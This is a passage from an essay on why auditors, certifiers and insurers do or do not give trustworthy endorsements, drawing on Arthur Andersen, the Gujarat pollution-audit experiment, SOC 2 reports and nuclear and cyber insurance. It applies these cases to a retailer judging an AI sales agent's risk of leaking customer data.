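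But the partners who dealt with Enron did not bear all of the firm's loss. A partner in charge of a large client gets much of the credit for its fees, while hundreds of colleagues share the damage if the audit fails. Suppose keeping Enron was worth $1 million to the partner in charge, and the firm's collapse would cost that partner $4 million in capital and future earnings. With the same 50 per cent chance of collapse after a failed audit, the partner's threshold is 1 / (0.5 × 4), or 50 per cent. The figures are illustrative, but a partner in this position can gain from signing accounts that the other partners would want to reject.

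The other partners can protect themselves only if someone who doesn't depend on the client can overrule the partner in charge. Andersen had a group of in-house specialists for this purpose. One of them, Carl Bass, objected to some of Enron's accounting, and in 2001 the firm took him off Enron matters after Enron complained. An AI buyer that relies on a large validator's capital could ask who inside the validator can refuse to endorse a claim, and whether that person's pay depends on keeping the client.

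The effect of the consulting fees is harder to judge. A judge in the Enron litigation accepted that fees gave Andersen an incentive to ignore warning signs, but Honigsberg and colleagues cite a 2007 case in which another court rejected fees as evidence of bad intent. Large clients can also make auditors more cautious, because a failed audit of a famous company leads to bigger lawsuits and more bad publicity. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to companies they audited and created a public board to oversee auditors, but companies kept the right to choose and pay their auditors.

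Anne Beyer, an accounting professor quoted by Stanford GSB (2007), notes that the shares of Andersen's other clients fell when the Enron news broke. Investors may have doubted those companies' accounts, or they may have realised that Andersen would be unable to pay if those accounts were wrong too.

Andersen's collapse shows that a very large potential loss is not always enough to prevent a bad endorsement, because the people who decide whether to endorse may bear little of it. The case does not prove that liability is useless, since the public would probably never have heard of an auditor who rejected false accounts for fear of lawsuits.

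### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in India that changed who chose and paid auditors but left their liability alone. The researchers worked with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories have had to submit yearly audits since 1996. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimneys, and sends the results to the plant and the regulator.

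The system had formal safeguards. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, an audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors that filed false reports. But each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, or $480 at the time, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

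Duflo and colleagues took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits and randomly put about half into a new system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
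4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-checked some of the plants that were under the old system, without warning the auditors beforehand. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements at the same plants.

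| Share of readings | Old system: auditors | Old system: re-checks | New system: auditors | New system: re-checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, all pollutants | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |
| Just under the limit (75–100% of it), airborne particles | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors made up passing results for many plants that were breaking the law. They usually put the false readings just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent, although too many readings still fell just under the limit.

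In the second year, fifteen audit firms worked under both systems, and these firms reported more violations at plants under the new one. Better auditors choosing to join the new system therefore cannot explain the improvement. The same firm could report honestly or dishonestly depending on who had hired it.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 per cent where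 it was only slightly over. Some of the average difference came from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

None of these auditors had to post a bond or accept greater liability for damages. The threshold model helps explain why they became more honest anyway. Under the old system, an auditor earned its fee and next year's work by passing the plant. Under the new one, it received the same fee whatever it reported, so F + V, the gain from endorsing, was close to zero. Even a small expected penalty for a false report was then enough to make honest reporting the better choice. Auditors still risked losing up to 17,500 rupees per audit under the pay scheme, and one caught by the re-checks might have lost future assignments or its licence.

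The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They argue that each part depended on the others. With a flat fee and no re-checks, an auditor could invent the numbers without visiting the plant. With re-checks alone, plants could still hire the most lenient auditor they could find. With random assignment but no decent fee, auditors would not be paid enough to cover the cost of the measurements.

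Accuracy pay started a year later than the rest of the new system. Reported pollution at plants in the system fell through the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when accuracy pay began. This suggests that accuracy pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing, so something else may have changed at the same time.

Copying the Gujarat reforms would require a regulator that acts on bad reports and a harm that a second team can measure soon after the first. Testers could re-check an AI agent for ordinary data leaks within days if nobody had updated it in between, but they could not re-check a claim that a catastrophe has a one in 10,000 chance per year. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and re-checkers might eventually collude. They suggest longer assignments where an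 auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as would probably be the case with a complicated AI developer.

Dontoh's *Financial Statements Insurance* proposes that companies buy insurance that compensates investors for errors in their accounts, and that the insurer appoint and pay the auditor. The company would no longer choose its auditor, and the insurer would want an accurate audit because it would pay for errors. Companies with better accounts could advertise their lower premiums, much as lenders in Thakor's model of insured debt learn about a borrower from the cover it buys. The auditor would depend on the insurer for future work, which is an improvement only if the insurer keeps enough of the risk to want an accurate audit.

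### Security reports for software companies

Software companies in 2026 still mostly choose their own security auditors. If the retailer asks the sales agent's developer for proof that it protects customer data, the developer may well send a SOC 2 report. In this report, a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over its information systems, using criteria from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. A Type I report describes the controls on one date, and a Type II report also covers how well they worked over several months. Good controls should prevent failures such as the exposed customer databases that Fowler found.

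Many companies prepare for the audit with software that collects evidence for them, and the software provider may also introduce them to an auditor. In March 2026 an anonymous group alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that the startup Delve, one of these providers, produced fake evidence, wrote auditors' conclusions for them, and sent clients to "certification mills" that approved whatever they received. The group also alleged that supposedly American audit firms were Indian companies operating through American shell companies.

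The allegations rest partly on 494 leaked SOC 2 reports. According to Cyber Matters' *The Delve Reckoning*, 493 of them were essentially the same document, with the same grammatical errors, and all 259 Type II reports stated that the client had no security incidents. Delve denied generating reports. According to Development Corporate, Delve said that it gives auditors templates and that the audit firms are independent and accredited.

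Shared templates could explain much identical text, but they poorly explain the further accusation that conclusions were written before the auditor had seen any evidence. The lack of incidents is harder to interpret. If each client had a 5 per cent chance of an incident serious enough to report, the chance that all 259 had none would be about 1 in 600,000. If the chance was only 0.5 per cent, because the clients were small and the reporting period was short, it would be about 27 per cent. The incident count therefore adds little without knowing how often similar companies report incidents. The strongest evidence would be the auditors' working papers, which would show whether they had tested anything.

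RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026), a press release from a compliance firm with a commercial interest in the subject, compares the market for SOC 2 reports to the one that destroyed Andersen. The conflict of interest is similar, but the financial exposure is very different, because Andersen had billions of dollars to lose. Suppose a shell company with $50,000 in assets charges $5,000 for a report, and a client's failure would have a 10 per cent chance of being traced to it. Its threshold is $5,000 / (0.1 × $50,000), or 100 per cent, so it would expect to break even by approving a client that is certain to leak.

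The consequences of a bad report may instead fall on the people who trusted it. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves be held liable and have to answer to regulators. The retailer might also be unable to recover its losses from the auditor, since in many American states a careless auditor owes damages only to its client and a limited group of others.

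KPMG, a large audit firm that competes for this work, advises companies to check whether an auditor is still independent if it has a business relationship with the provider of their compliance software. An auditor that gets most of its clients through one provider has a reason to please that provider, even if no single client matters much to it. In the threshold model, V then includes every future referral from the provider, and refusing one client could put them all at risk.

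In October 2026, the AICPA opened a public consultation on proposed changes to its SOC 2 criteria (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). That month it also launched a certification for AI systems with AIUC (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Even if new criteria change what auditors look for, the same party will still hire the auditor.

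Buyers could adopt part of the Gujarat system without waiting for a regulator. A retailer with twenty software suppliers could reserve the right to re-test in its contracts, pay a firm it chooses to re-check four randomly selected suppliers each year, and stop accepting reports from any auditor whose findings the re-checks contradicted. One retailer's refusal would do an auditor little harm, but if many large buyers pooled their results, a lenient auditor would lose the clients that had hired it for its leniency, because its reports would no longer help them make sales.

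## When insurers inspect, and when they exclude, reprice or litigate instead

Few retailers will re-test their suppliers, but many will ask whether the developer of an AI agent is insured. They may hope that the insurer, which would have to pay for a leak, has already done the checking. *Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues more generally that private insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments, because insurers are better at gathering information about risk and lose money when they misjudge it.

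Applied to an AI agent, the argument has four steps:

1. The insurer pays if the agent causes harm.
2. It therefore wants to know how likely the harm is.
3. It therefore inspects the agent, and asks for changes if it finds problems.
4. Its willingness to insure therefore tells everyone else that the agent is reasonably safe.

At each step the insurer has cheaper ways to protect itself, and most of them tell the retailer nothing about the agent.

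### What an insurer can do instead of inspecting

An insurer worried about leaks can exclude them from the policy or cap what it pays for them, and either option costs far less than an inspection. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) describes insurers' growing use of AI exclusions as "regulating by withdrawal".

An insurer may also cover a harm it has never considered. Before September 2001, American commercial policies usually covered terrorism at no extra charge, according to Trout. A property owner could truthfully say that an insurer had accepted a risk it had never assessed. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold. Life insurers had modelled pandemics for years and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Business-interruption insurers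 took heavy losses, partly because courts rejected their belief that they had excluded pandemics. A retailer should therefore treat a policy as weak evidence about leaks unless it explicitly covers them.

Even an insurer that knows it covers leaks can profit without telling good agents from bad, as in the earlier market of a hundred agents. It can often do this by basing premiums on a client's size and industry. In a new market, it can sell small policies without much research and wait to learn from claims how common leaks are.

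An inspection also has to save the insurer more than it costs. In the hundred-agent market, an insurer that charges $1.5 million for a $50 million policy, and pays for half of all leaks, makes an average of $1 million on each of the ninety sound agents and loses $2.25 million on each of the ten leaky ones. Reliably identifying the ten leaky agents would save it $22.5 million, so inspecting all hundred would be worth up to $225,000 per agent. If the agents were just as dangerous but the premium and the limit were both fifty times smaller, the same inspection would be worth only $4,500 per agent, which might pay for a questionnaire and a day or two of an engineer's time.

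A cheaper method is to check only the clients that make a claim. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a condensed version of Ben-Shahar and Logue's article, explains that insurers often accept what an applicant tells them unless something looks wrong. If the client later makes a claim, the insurer scrutinizes the application and can cancel the policy and refuse to pay if it finds a material falsehood. In the example, about three developers in a hundred have a leak each year, so the insurer investigates about three applications instead of a hundred. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend this as an inexpensive way to keep applicants honest. But it does not help the retailer, which relied on the policy before anyone had checked the application and may find after a leak that the developer has no cover.

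The insurer can also fight claims. A liability policy pays what the developer legally owes, which may be much less than the harm. An insurer can reduce its payments by preventing leaks or by making them harder to prove in court, and Trout expects it to choose whichever is cheaper. In the threshold model, good lawyers lower q, the chance that the insurer has to pay, so the insurer can profitably cover a more dangerous agent.

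Finally, as noted earlier, an insurer that inspects an agent and finds it worrying can simply charge more.

### Insurers that did inspect

Steam boilers were among the first machines that insurers inspected systematically. Engineers and businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company in 1866, a year after the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,000 people. The company's inspectors looked for corrosion, cracked plates and faulty safety valves, and the company could refuse cover until the owner made repairs. Boiler explosions eventually became much rarer, but steel also improved and many states adopted an engineering code, so it is hard to say how much the inspectors contributed.

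Inspection by insurers suited boilers because they failed in a few well-understood ways, an inspector could see most of the warning signs, and a sound boiler usually stayed sound for at least three months. A developer may change an AI agent several times in that period.

Electricity brought a different problem, because a building might contain hundreds of wires, switches and fittings, and an insurer could hardly test them all. In 1894 fire insurers backed the electrical engineer William Merrill in setting up the Chicago laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. It tested whether types of equipment could start or spread a fire. An insurer could then ask whether a building used approved equipment, and manufacturers had a reason to redesign products that failed. Two years later, fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association, which writes model safety codes. According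 to CSIS, state and local governments almost always adopt such codes, partly because insurers grade how strictly each community enforces them and set prices accordingly.

American car insurers have funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety since 1959. It crashes new cars, publishes ratings of how well they protect occupants, and has influenced car design for decades. Trout credits insurers' crash ratings and their lobbying for airbags with contributing to a 90 per cent fall in deaths per mile over the twentieth century. That contribution must be fairly limited, since the century was more than half over when the Institute opened, and roads, seat belts and medical care also improved.

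The laboratory and the Institute shared their test results with people who had no policy with the insurers that backed them. A car buyer learns much more from a crash rating than from knowing that the car is insured, because insurers also cover cars with poor ratings. A retailer would likewise learn more from an AI insurer's published test results than from its list of clients.

The nuclear industry offers the best evidence that an insurer can judge individual clients. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurers that covers power plants' liability to the public, employs nuclear engineers and regularly inspects the plants. It gives each plant an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the plant's premium. Trout reports that these ratings correlate with the government regulator's findings and with a safety index that the industry's own inspection body normally keeps private.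 The insurers could apparently tell safer plants from less safe ones, as they must for their endorsement to be informative.

Nuclear insurers may also have judged the overall danger well. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years, while a 1975 government report had estimated once in 20,000. For a hundred reactors, those rates mean an accident every four years and one every two centuries, respectively. A 1992 study of actual events found that the insurers' figure had been closer. But a premium gives only an upper bound on the insurer's own estimate of the probability, so some of the apparent foresight may have been cautious pricing.

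Inspection did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, when American Nuclear Insurers already covered the operator's liability to the public. Serious incidents at American plants have since fallen by more than 90%, but insurers may not be the reason. Plant operators set up their own inspection body after the accident, and the government regulator was inspecting plants throughout.

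### The fuel-tank test

These histories all lack a comparison with similar machines that insurers did not inspect. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, came closer to providing one. They studied petrol stations' underground fuel tanks. Old tanks corrode and leak into groundwater, and the clean-up can cost more than a small station owner has. Many American states therefore ran funds that paid for clean-ups, and charged owners the same for new tanks as for rusting ones.

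Suppose an old tank has a 5 per cent yearly chance of a leak that costs $100,000 to clean up, and a new one has a 1 per cent chance. A private insurer that prices by risk would charge about $4,000 a year more to cover the old tank. A state fund with a flat fee charges the same for both, so the owner saves nothing on coverage by replacing the old tank.

In the 1990s Michigan stopped using its state fund for new leaks, and tank owners turned to private insurers, which charged more for riskier tanks. Yin and colleagues compared leaks there with leaks in states that kept their funds, and found that the switch reduced the number of leaks by more than 20 per cent, mainly because owners closed or replaced tanks that were likely to leak. The states may differ in other ways, but the study used records of individual sites over 14 years, which makes it much better evidence than a general fall in accidents.

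The study compared private insurance with a public fund that had blunted owners' incentives, not with having no insurance. It therefore shows that insurance priced by risk is safer than insurance at a flat rate, but it can't show that insured owners were more careful than uninsured ones would have been. The insurers could also assess risk easily, because a tank's age and construction are simple to record and predict leaks fairly well. Nobody has found an equally simple list of features that predicts whether an AI agent will leak information.

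Other research on pollution insurance suggests that its effect depends on the size of the harm. In studies Trout reviews, insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made pollution worse and at best reduced it slightly, while insurance against oil spills and leaking storage tanks appeared to reduce harm.

### Directors, employers and their lawyers

Directors' and officers' insurance pays when shareholders sue a company's leaders, for example over false accounts. The insurer can lose a great deal from one fraud, so it has a reason to watch how the company is run. But in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, Baker and Griffith (2006) found that insurers did little to monitor companies or prevent misconduct once they had sold the policy.

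The executives an insurer would have to monitor also have a large say in which policy the company buys, so they can choose a less intrusive insurer. An AI developer's managers could do the same. Several insurers usually share the cover for a large company, so each would bear the full cost and awkwardness of monitoring but save only its own part of the loss.

Employers can buy insurance against discrimination and harassment claims. Talesh (2015) found that insurers in this market put most of their effort into teaching employers to avoid lawsuits, rather than into making workplaces fairer. Some of the advice may do both, since training managers and investigating complaints can prevent some discrimination. But an employer can also keep careful records that would look good in court while its managers treat staff no better. An insurer that judges employers by their paperwork may accept this, because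 the paperwork lowers its costs.

### What cyber insurers learned from attacks

Cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches, is the closest precedent for insuring AI agents. The technology changes quickly, victims often keep incidents quiet, and much depends on software details that outsiders can't easily see. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that cyber insurers did little to reduce their clients' risk, and that AI insurers will probably do no better for many kinds of harm.

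Cyber insurers began mainly by covering breaches of personal data, because state laws required companies to report those breaches, which gave insurers some figures to work from. They knew much less about other attacks. They usually assessed clients with a long questionnaire, which might cover whether a company used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) but often not whether the company had set it up properly. They based most premiums on the client's revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. In 2019 and 2020, a surge in ransomware, in which attackers lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

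Insurers often couldn't learn from the attacks they paid for because lawyers kept them from finding out what had happened. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on interviews with more than sixty lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others about what follows a breach. A lawyer, often recommended by the insurer, hires the technical investigators so that their findings count as part of legal advice and are harder for opponents in a lawsuit to obtain. To strengthen that protection, many lawyers tell the investigators not to recommend improvements and limit which of the victim's staff can hear the findings. Increasingly, they also ask for no final report.

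Insurers almost never receive anything in writing. Most get a phone call in which the lawyer answers factual questions. One broker described lawyers who presented slides to insurers but would not let them keep copies or take photographs. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020, one underwriter rebuilt their company's approach to the risk from "my understanding and not from real data".

Schwarcz and colleagues explain that insurers accept this, even though they are paying for the investigation, because the same policy usually pays for any lawsuit after the breach. A frank report that reached the other side could cost the insurer more than it saved. Insurers also feared losing clients if they insisted on seeing reports, and some would not have known what to do with them. Interviews can't show how common each practice is, but lawyers and insurers described much the same arrangement, even though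 they want different things from an investigation.

If AI insurers copy this practice, a leak from a sales agent could leave the developer, its insurer and its other customers without knowing what caused it. The insurer's financial exposure would then be a reason to keep information from the retailer. By 2022, some cyber insurers had begun to resist the practice. One had drafted a policy requiring clients to hand over every investigator's report, and a foreign insurer had refused to pay a claim until it saw the report.

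Trout reads the cyber record more favourably. In 2017, the year of the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks, cyber insurers' losses were only 32.4 per cent of their premiums. Losses jumped in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and later returned to normal. The pandemic cannot be the whole explanation if, as Schwarcz and Wolff report, the surge in ransomware began in 2019. And since insurers usually aim for losses of 40 to 60 per cent of premiums, the 2017 figure may reflect high prices and careful exclusions more than good judgement. Trout accepts that market-wide profits are weak evidence of whether insurers can price a particular company's risk.

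Insurers persuaded or forced many companies to adopt basic protections. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard in the 2010s. More recently, according to Trout, insurers have begun to scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of waiting for a yearly questionnaire. This would suit AI agents better, since a scan can keep up with software that changes every week. CSIS regards insurers as a powerful influence on corporate cybersecurity, but concludes that the market matured without a proper way to verify what clients told insurers.

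### Less harm than what?

Supporters and critics disagree partly about what to compare insurance with. Suppose AI agents would cause ten serious leaks a year if no developer had insurance. Insurance makes developers less careful, which raises the number to fourteen, and insurers then bring it down to twelve with deductibles, inspections and risk-based premiums. Supporters can credit insurers with preventing two of the fourteen leaks, while critics can blame insurance for two more leaks than the original ten.

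Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* that most of what people call regulation by insurers limits damage that insurance itself would otherwise cause. For Ben-Shahar and Logue to be right that insurance makes people safer, there has to be less harm with insurance than there would be without it.

That can happen where, as Trout argues, people took too little care to begin with. Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of Lojack, a hidden transmitter that helps police recover a stolen car. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so each transmitter also helps to protect other people's cars. But its owner pays the whole cost, so too few people buy one. An insurer that covers many cars gains from the wider protection, and insurers often give a 20 per cent discount for installing a transmitter. Trout thinks AI developers also take too little care, because competitors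 share the benefits of their safety research and victims would bear much of the loss from a catastrophe.

Competition between insurers can encourage or discourage them from spending money on clients' safety. Ben-Shahar and Logue expect it to encourage them, because an insurer that finds a cheap way to make clients safer can lower its prices and win business. Abraham and Schwarcz point out that a rival can take the benefit. Suppose an insurer spends $50,000 on making a developer's agent safer, which reduces expected claims by $40,000 a year. The insurer gains $70,000 if the developer stays for three years, but loses $10,000 if a rival sees that the agent is now a good risk and wins the developer's business after one year. An insurer that expects to lose the developer that soon will not spend the money.

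The retailer wants to know which agents are safe, while the scholars ask whether insurers reduce harm. An insurer can reduce harm without showing which agents are safe. If every insurer makes every client adopt the same basic protection, leaks may become rarer, but buyers can't use insurance to tell developers apart. An insurer can also provide useful information without preventing anything, as bond insurers did when they picked towns whose credit ratings later improved. Sometimes an insurer does both. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor their driving in exchange for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, and the volunteers became 30 per cent safer still once the monitoring began.

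### Telling the cases apart

Trout's paper tries to explain why some insurers reduce harm and others don't. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which would benefit if governments required developers to buy AI insurance, but the paper states that AIUC did not fund the research and that the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative supported it. Several of the conclusions are also awkward for AI insurers. Trout expects a broad insurance requirement with low coverage limits to achieve little, and recommends one that covers only catastrophes caused by a few leading developers.

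Trout argues that insurers make more effort when they have a few large policies than many small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. This fits the inspection example, in which the same inspection was worth fifty times as much under the larger policy. Specialised insurers also tend to do better than general ones, because they can employ experts such as nuclear engineers. Abraham and Schwarcz accept this point, although they are sceptical about insurers in general. Many of the most successful cases involve mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders.

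Liability should be clear and preferably strict, so that whoever caused the harm pays even if they were not careless. Insurers then have less to litigate, and preventing accidents becomes the better way to save money. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a Californian policy group that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a developer that owes nothing for a harm has nothing to insure. Trout's main example is American workers' compensation. In the 1910s states began to make employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault, insurers sent in inspectors and safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Technology also improved over those years, so insurers can't be credited with all of the reduction. But Ben-Shahar and Logue also report some direct evidence that workplaces became safer when insurers based premiums on each employer's past claims, especially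 at larger firms.

The last condition is that competitors should not capture much of the benefit of an insurer's safety work. American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on some of the cover that nuclear plants must buy, so a rival can't wait for it to make a plant safer and then take the client. But a monopoly can be harmful if companies are liable only when they are careless. Courts often judge carelessness by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry could keep claims down by discouraging anyone from raising the standard. Strict liability removes this incentive because companies must pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful.

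These conditions do not explain every case. Baker and Griffith found that insurers did little monitoring even though large companies buy a great deal of directors' insurance, while fuel-tank leaks fell even though the policies were small and numerous. Tank insurers could set a useful price from a few easily checked facts, whereas directors' insurers would have had to detect fraud that the client was hiding. How easily an insurer can observe the risk may therefore matter at least as much as the size of the policy.

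In most of these respects, insuring the retailer's sales agent is more like cyber insurance than like insuring a nuclear plant. Many developers will buy fairly small policies from competing insurers, and the law on who pays for a data leak is unsettled. But an insurer can test a working agent far more cheaply than it can test a reactor's response to an accident. It could run thousands of attempts to extract customer data before selling the policy, and repeat them after every major update. It would also have to inspect the databases around the agent.

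A retailer can ask the developer what the insurer tested, what changes it required, and how the premium would have differed without them. The retailer can also require, in its own contract, a written explanation of what caused any leak. If the developer can show only a questionnaire and a certificate of insurance, the insurer may never have examined the agent.

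## Co-sponsorship: validators that funded, built or helped sell what they endorse

Suppose the insurer did test the sales agent thoroughly, and the retailer then learns that the developer owns the insurer. The test results haven't changed, but the retailer has a new reason to doubt them. Co-sponsorship means a validator has helped fund, build, own, publish or sell what it endorses, or the developer has helped fund or own the validator. It takes four main forms.

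| Tie | Usual effect on the endorsement | What the parties should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The developer funds or owns the validator | More favourable, because a harsh verdict puts future money at risk | The developer's share of the validator's income, and who can end the funding |
| The validator invests in the developer | More favourable, because praise raises the value of the stake | How large the stake is, when the validator bought it, and when it may sell |
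| The two write the standard together | Easier to earn, because the developer can keep out tests it would fail | Who drafted the standard, and which tests they dropped |
| The two publish or market the result together | More selective, because bad results may never appear | Who could edit, delay or stop publication |

A jointly written standard can mislead buyers even if the validator is honest and makes no mistakes. Suppose ten of 100 agents leak, eight through their databases and two through their chat replies. The developers persuade a certifier to adopt a standard that covers only chat. The certifier correctly fails two agents and passes the other 98, so a certified agent has about an 8 per cent chance of leaking (8 in 98), compared with 10 per cent for an agent picked at random. Putting more of the certifier's money at risk would not help, because it endorsed only the claim that the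 chat replies are safe, which is true.

Keeping developers out of the drafting excludes the people who know the most about how their systems fail. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, has published its members' approach to third-party assessments, which they would use "where appropriate". A buyer would want to know who decides when an assessment is appropriate.

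Some tests are impossible without the developer's help. Developers almost never hand over the model itself, so an evaluator normally has to send its questions over the internet to the model's owner, who could then prepare for them next time. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, the auditing organisation where Brundage works, tested Google's Gemini on questions that Google could not see. Hardware checks and agreed redactions kept each side's secrets from the other. AVERI could not have hidden the questions without Google's help in running the pilot, but it still had to rely on Google for some of the proof.

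### Lenders with a tie to the deal

Mortgage securities can be used to test whether ties like these make judgments worse. Each deal has a sponsor, which assembles the pool of loans, an originator, which makes the loans, and a servicer, which collects the payments. The San Francisco Fed (2010) explained that critics objected because separate firms often did these jobs for fees that did not depend on how the loans performed. In some deals, however, the originator belonged to the same group as the sponsor or the servicer.

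*How Important is Having Skin in the Game?* (Demiroglu and James, 2012) found that loans in deals with such ties defaulted significantly less often, which suggests that the ties did not simply make originators lenient. Investors seem to have expected fewer defaults, since they accepted lower initial yields on the securities. A larger share of the securities also got AAA ratings, though AAA ratings from those years are weak evidence of quality. An earlier draft, *Works of Friction?* (Demiroglu and James, 2009), covered pools created between 2003 and 2007 from Alt-A loans, which ranked between prime and subprime and often required little proof of income.

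The likely reason is that the tie left the originator's group with more of the losses. Mortgage News Daily's *Does Having "Skin in the Game" Matter in the Mortgage Business?* explains that a sponsor's sole, affiliated originator keeps more of both the risk and the profit. If better checks on borrowers cost $100,000 and prevent $300,000 of losses, half of which would fall on the sponsor, a group that owns both the sponsor and the originator gains $50,000 by paying for the checks, while an independent originator that has sold its loans outright gains nothing. When several originators supply one pool, each can also leave the careful work to the others.

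Lenders were not assigned to sponsors at random, so affiliated groups may have made safer loans for other reasons. In the commercial mortgage deals that Ashcraft and colleagues studied, affiliation had the opposite result, because first-loss investors used affiliated CDOs to get rid of their risk. A buyer who learns that two firms are related therefore also needs to find out who bears the losses to tell whether the relationship makes the loans safer or riskier.

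### Insurers that belong to their customers

Mutual insurers have some of the best records of preventing losses, even though they are owned by the companies they judge, which looks like a bad case of co-sponsorship. The nuclear industry set up several of its own, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*. One of them, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), insures American plants against accident damage and the cost of decontamination.

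AM Best, which rates insurers' ability to pay claims, praised NEIL's loss-prevention department in InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiary*. The department works closely with members and draws on a panel of nuclear engineers. Insurers pay AM Best for their ratings, so its praise is itself an issuer-pays endorsement. NEIL's contracts give a stronger reason to expect careful inspection.

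Each NEIL member may have to pay for accidents at other members' plants. Under NEIL's *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014), the operator of the South Texas Project paid an annual premium of $4.785 million. NEIL could charge up to ten times that amount, $47.85 million, as an additional "retrospective premium". Under the same plant's earlier policy, NEIL (2006), the annual premium was $1.963 million, the maximum retrospective premium was $19.63 million, and the cover was $500 million.

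The 2006 premium was about 0.4 per cent of the cover, so before expenses NEIL would have broken even if the yearly chance of an accident using up the whole limit was about 1 in 255. But a mutual's premium is a rougher guide to its estimate of the risk than a commercial insurer's, because a mutual can return spare money to its members or ask them for more. By the time The Insurer published *Nuclear mutual gets AM Best A rating for new Bermudian E&S carrier*, NEIL had suspended payments to members but had never demanded the extra premium. NEIL also has to make sure that members could afford that premium.

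A second layer of American insurance, for harm to the public, relies on the same principle. Under the standard policy text in eCFR's *§ 140.109 Appendix I*, it pays out only the retrospective premiums that the insurers actually collect from operators, plus a limited contribution from the insurers themselves.

Under the threshold model, ownership by customers need not weaken an endorsement. Suppose ten AI developers form a mutual insurer with equal shares, and one of them wants a $50 million policy for a premium of $1.5 million, with half of leaks leading to payment. The other nine would receive nine-tenths of the premium, $1.35 million, and bear nine-tenths of any claim, $45 million. Their threshold is 1.35 / (0.5 × 45), or 6 per cent, the same as an outside insurer's. This holds only if the nine, or someone they employ to act for them, decide whether to issue the policy.

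A captive is like a mutual with one member. When it pays a claim for a leak, the money comes from the developer's own group, which owed the damages anyway. The captive could therefore endorse an agent that was almost certain to leak without adding to the group's possible loss. Its policy can still be worth something if it sets aside money to pay victims, which the developer might otherwise have spent, or if an outside reinsurer has examined the agent and taken on part of the risk. A retailer should look at the money set aside or the reinsurer's terms and ignore the captive's opinion.

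Members of a mutual also need a shared inspector. If a $100,000 inspection saves a ten-member mutual $500,000, each member saves only $50,000, so none would pay for the inspection alone. NEIL's engineers do some of the inspecting. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which operators founded after Three Mile Island, inspects plants across the industry. Its teams include staff from other plants, who know where to look for problems, and its grades affect what NEIL charges.

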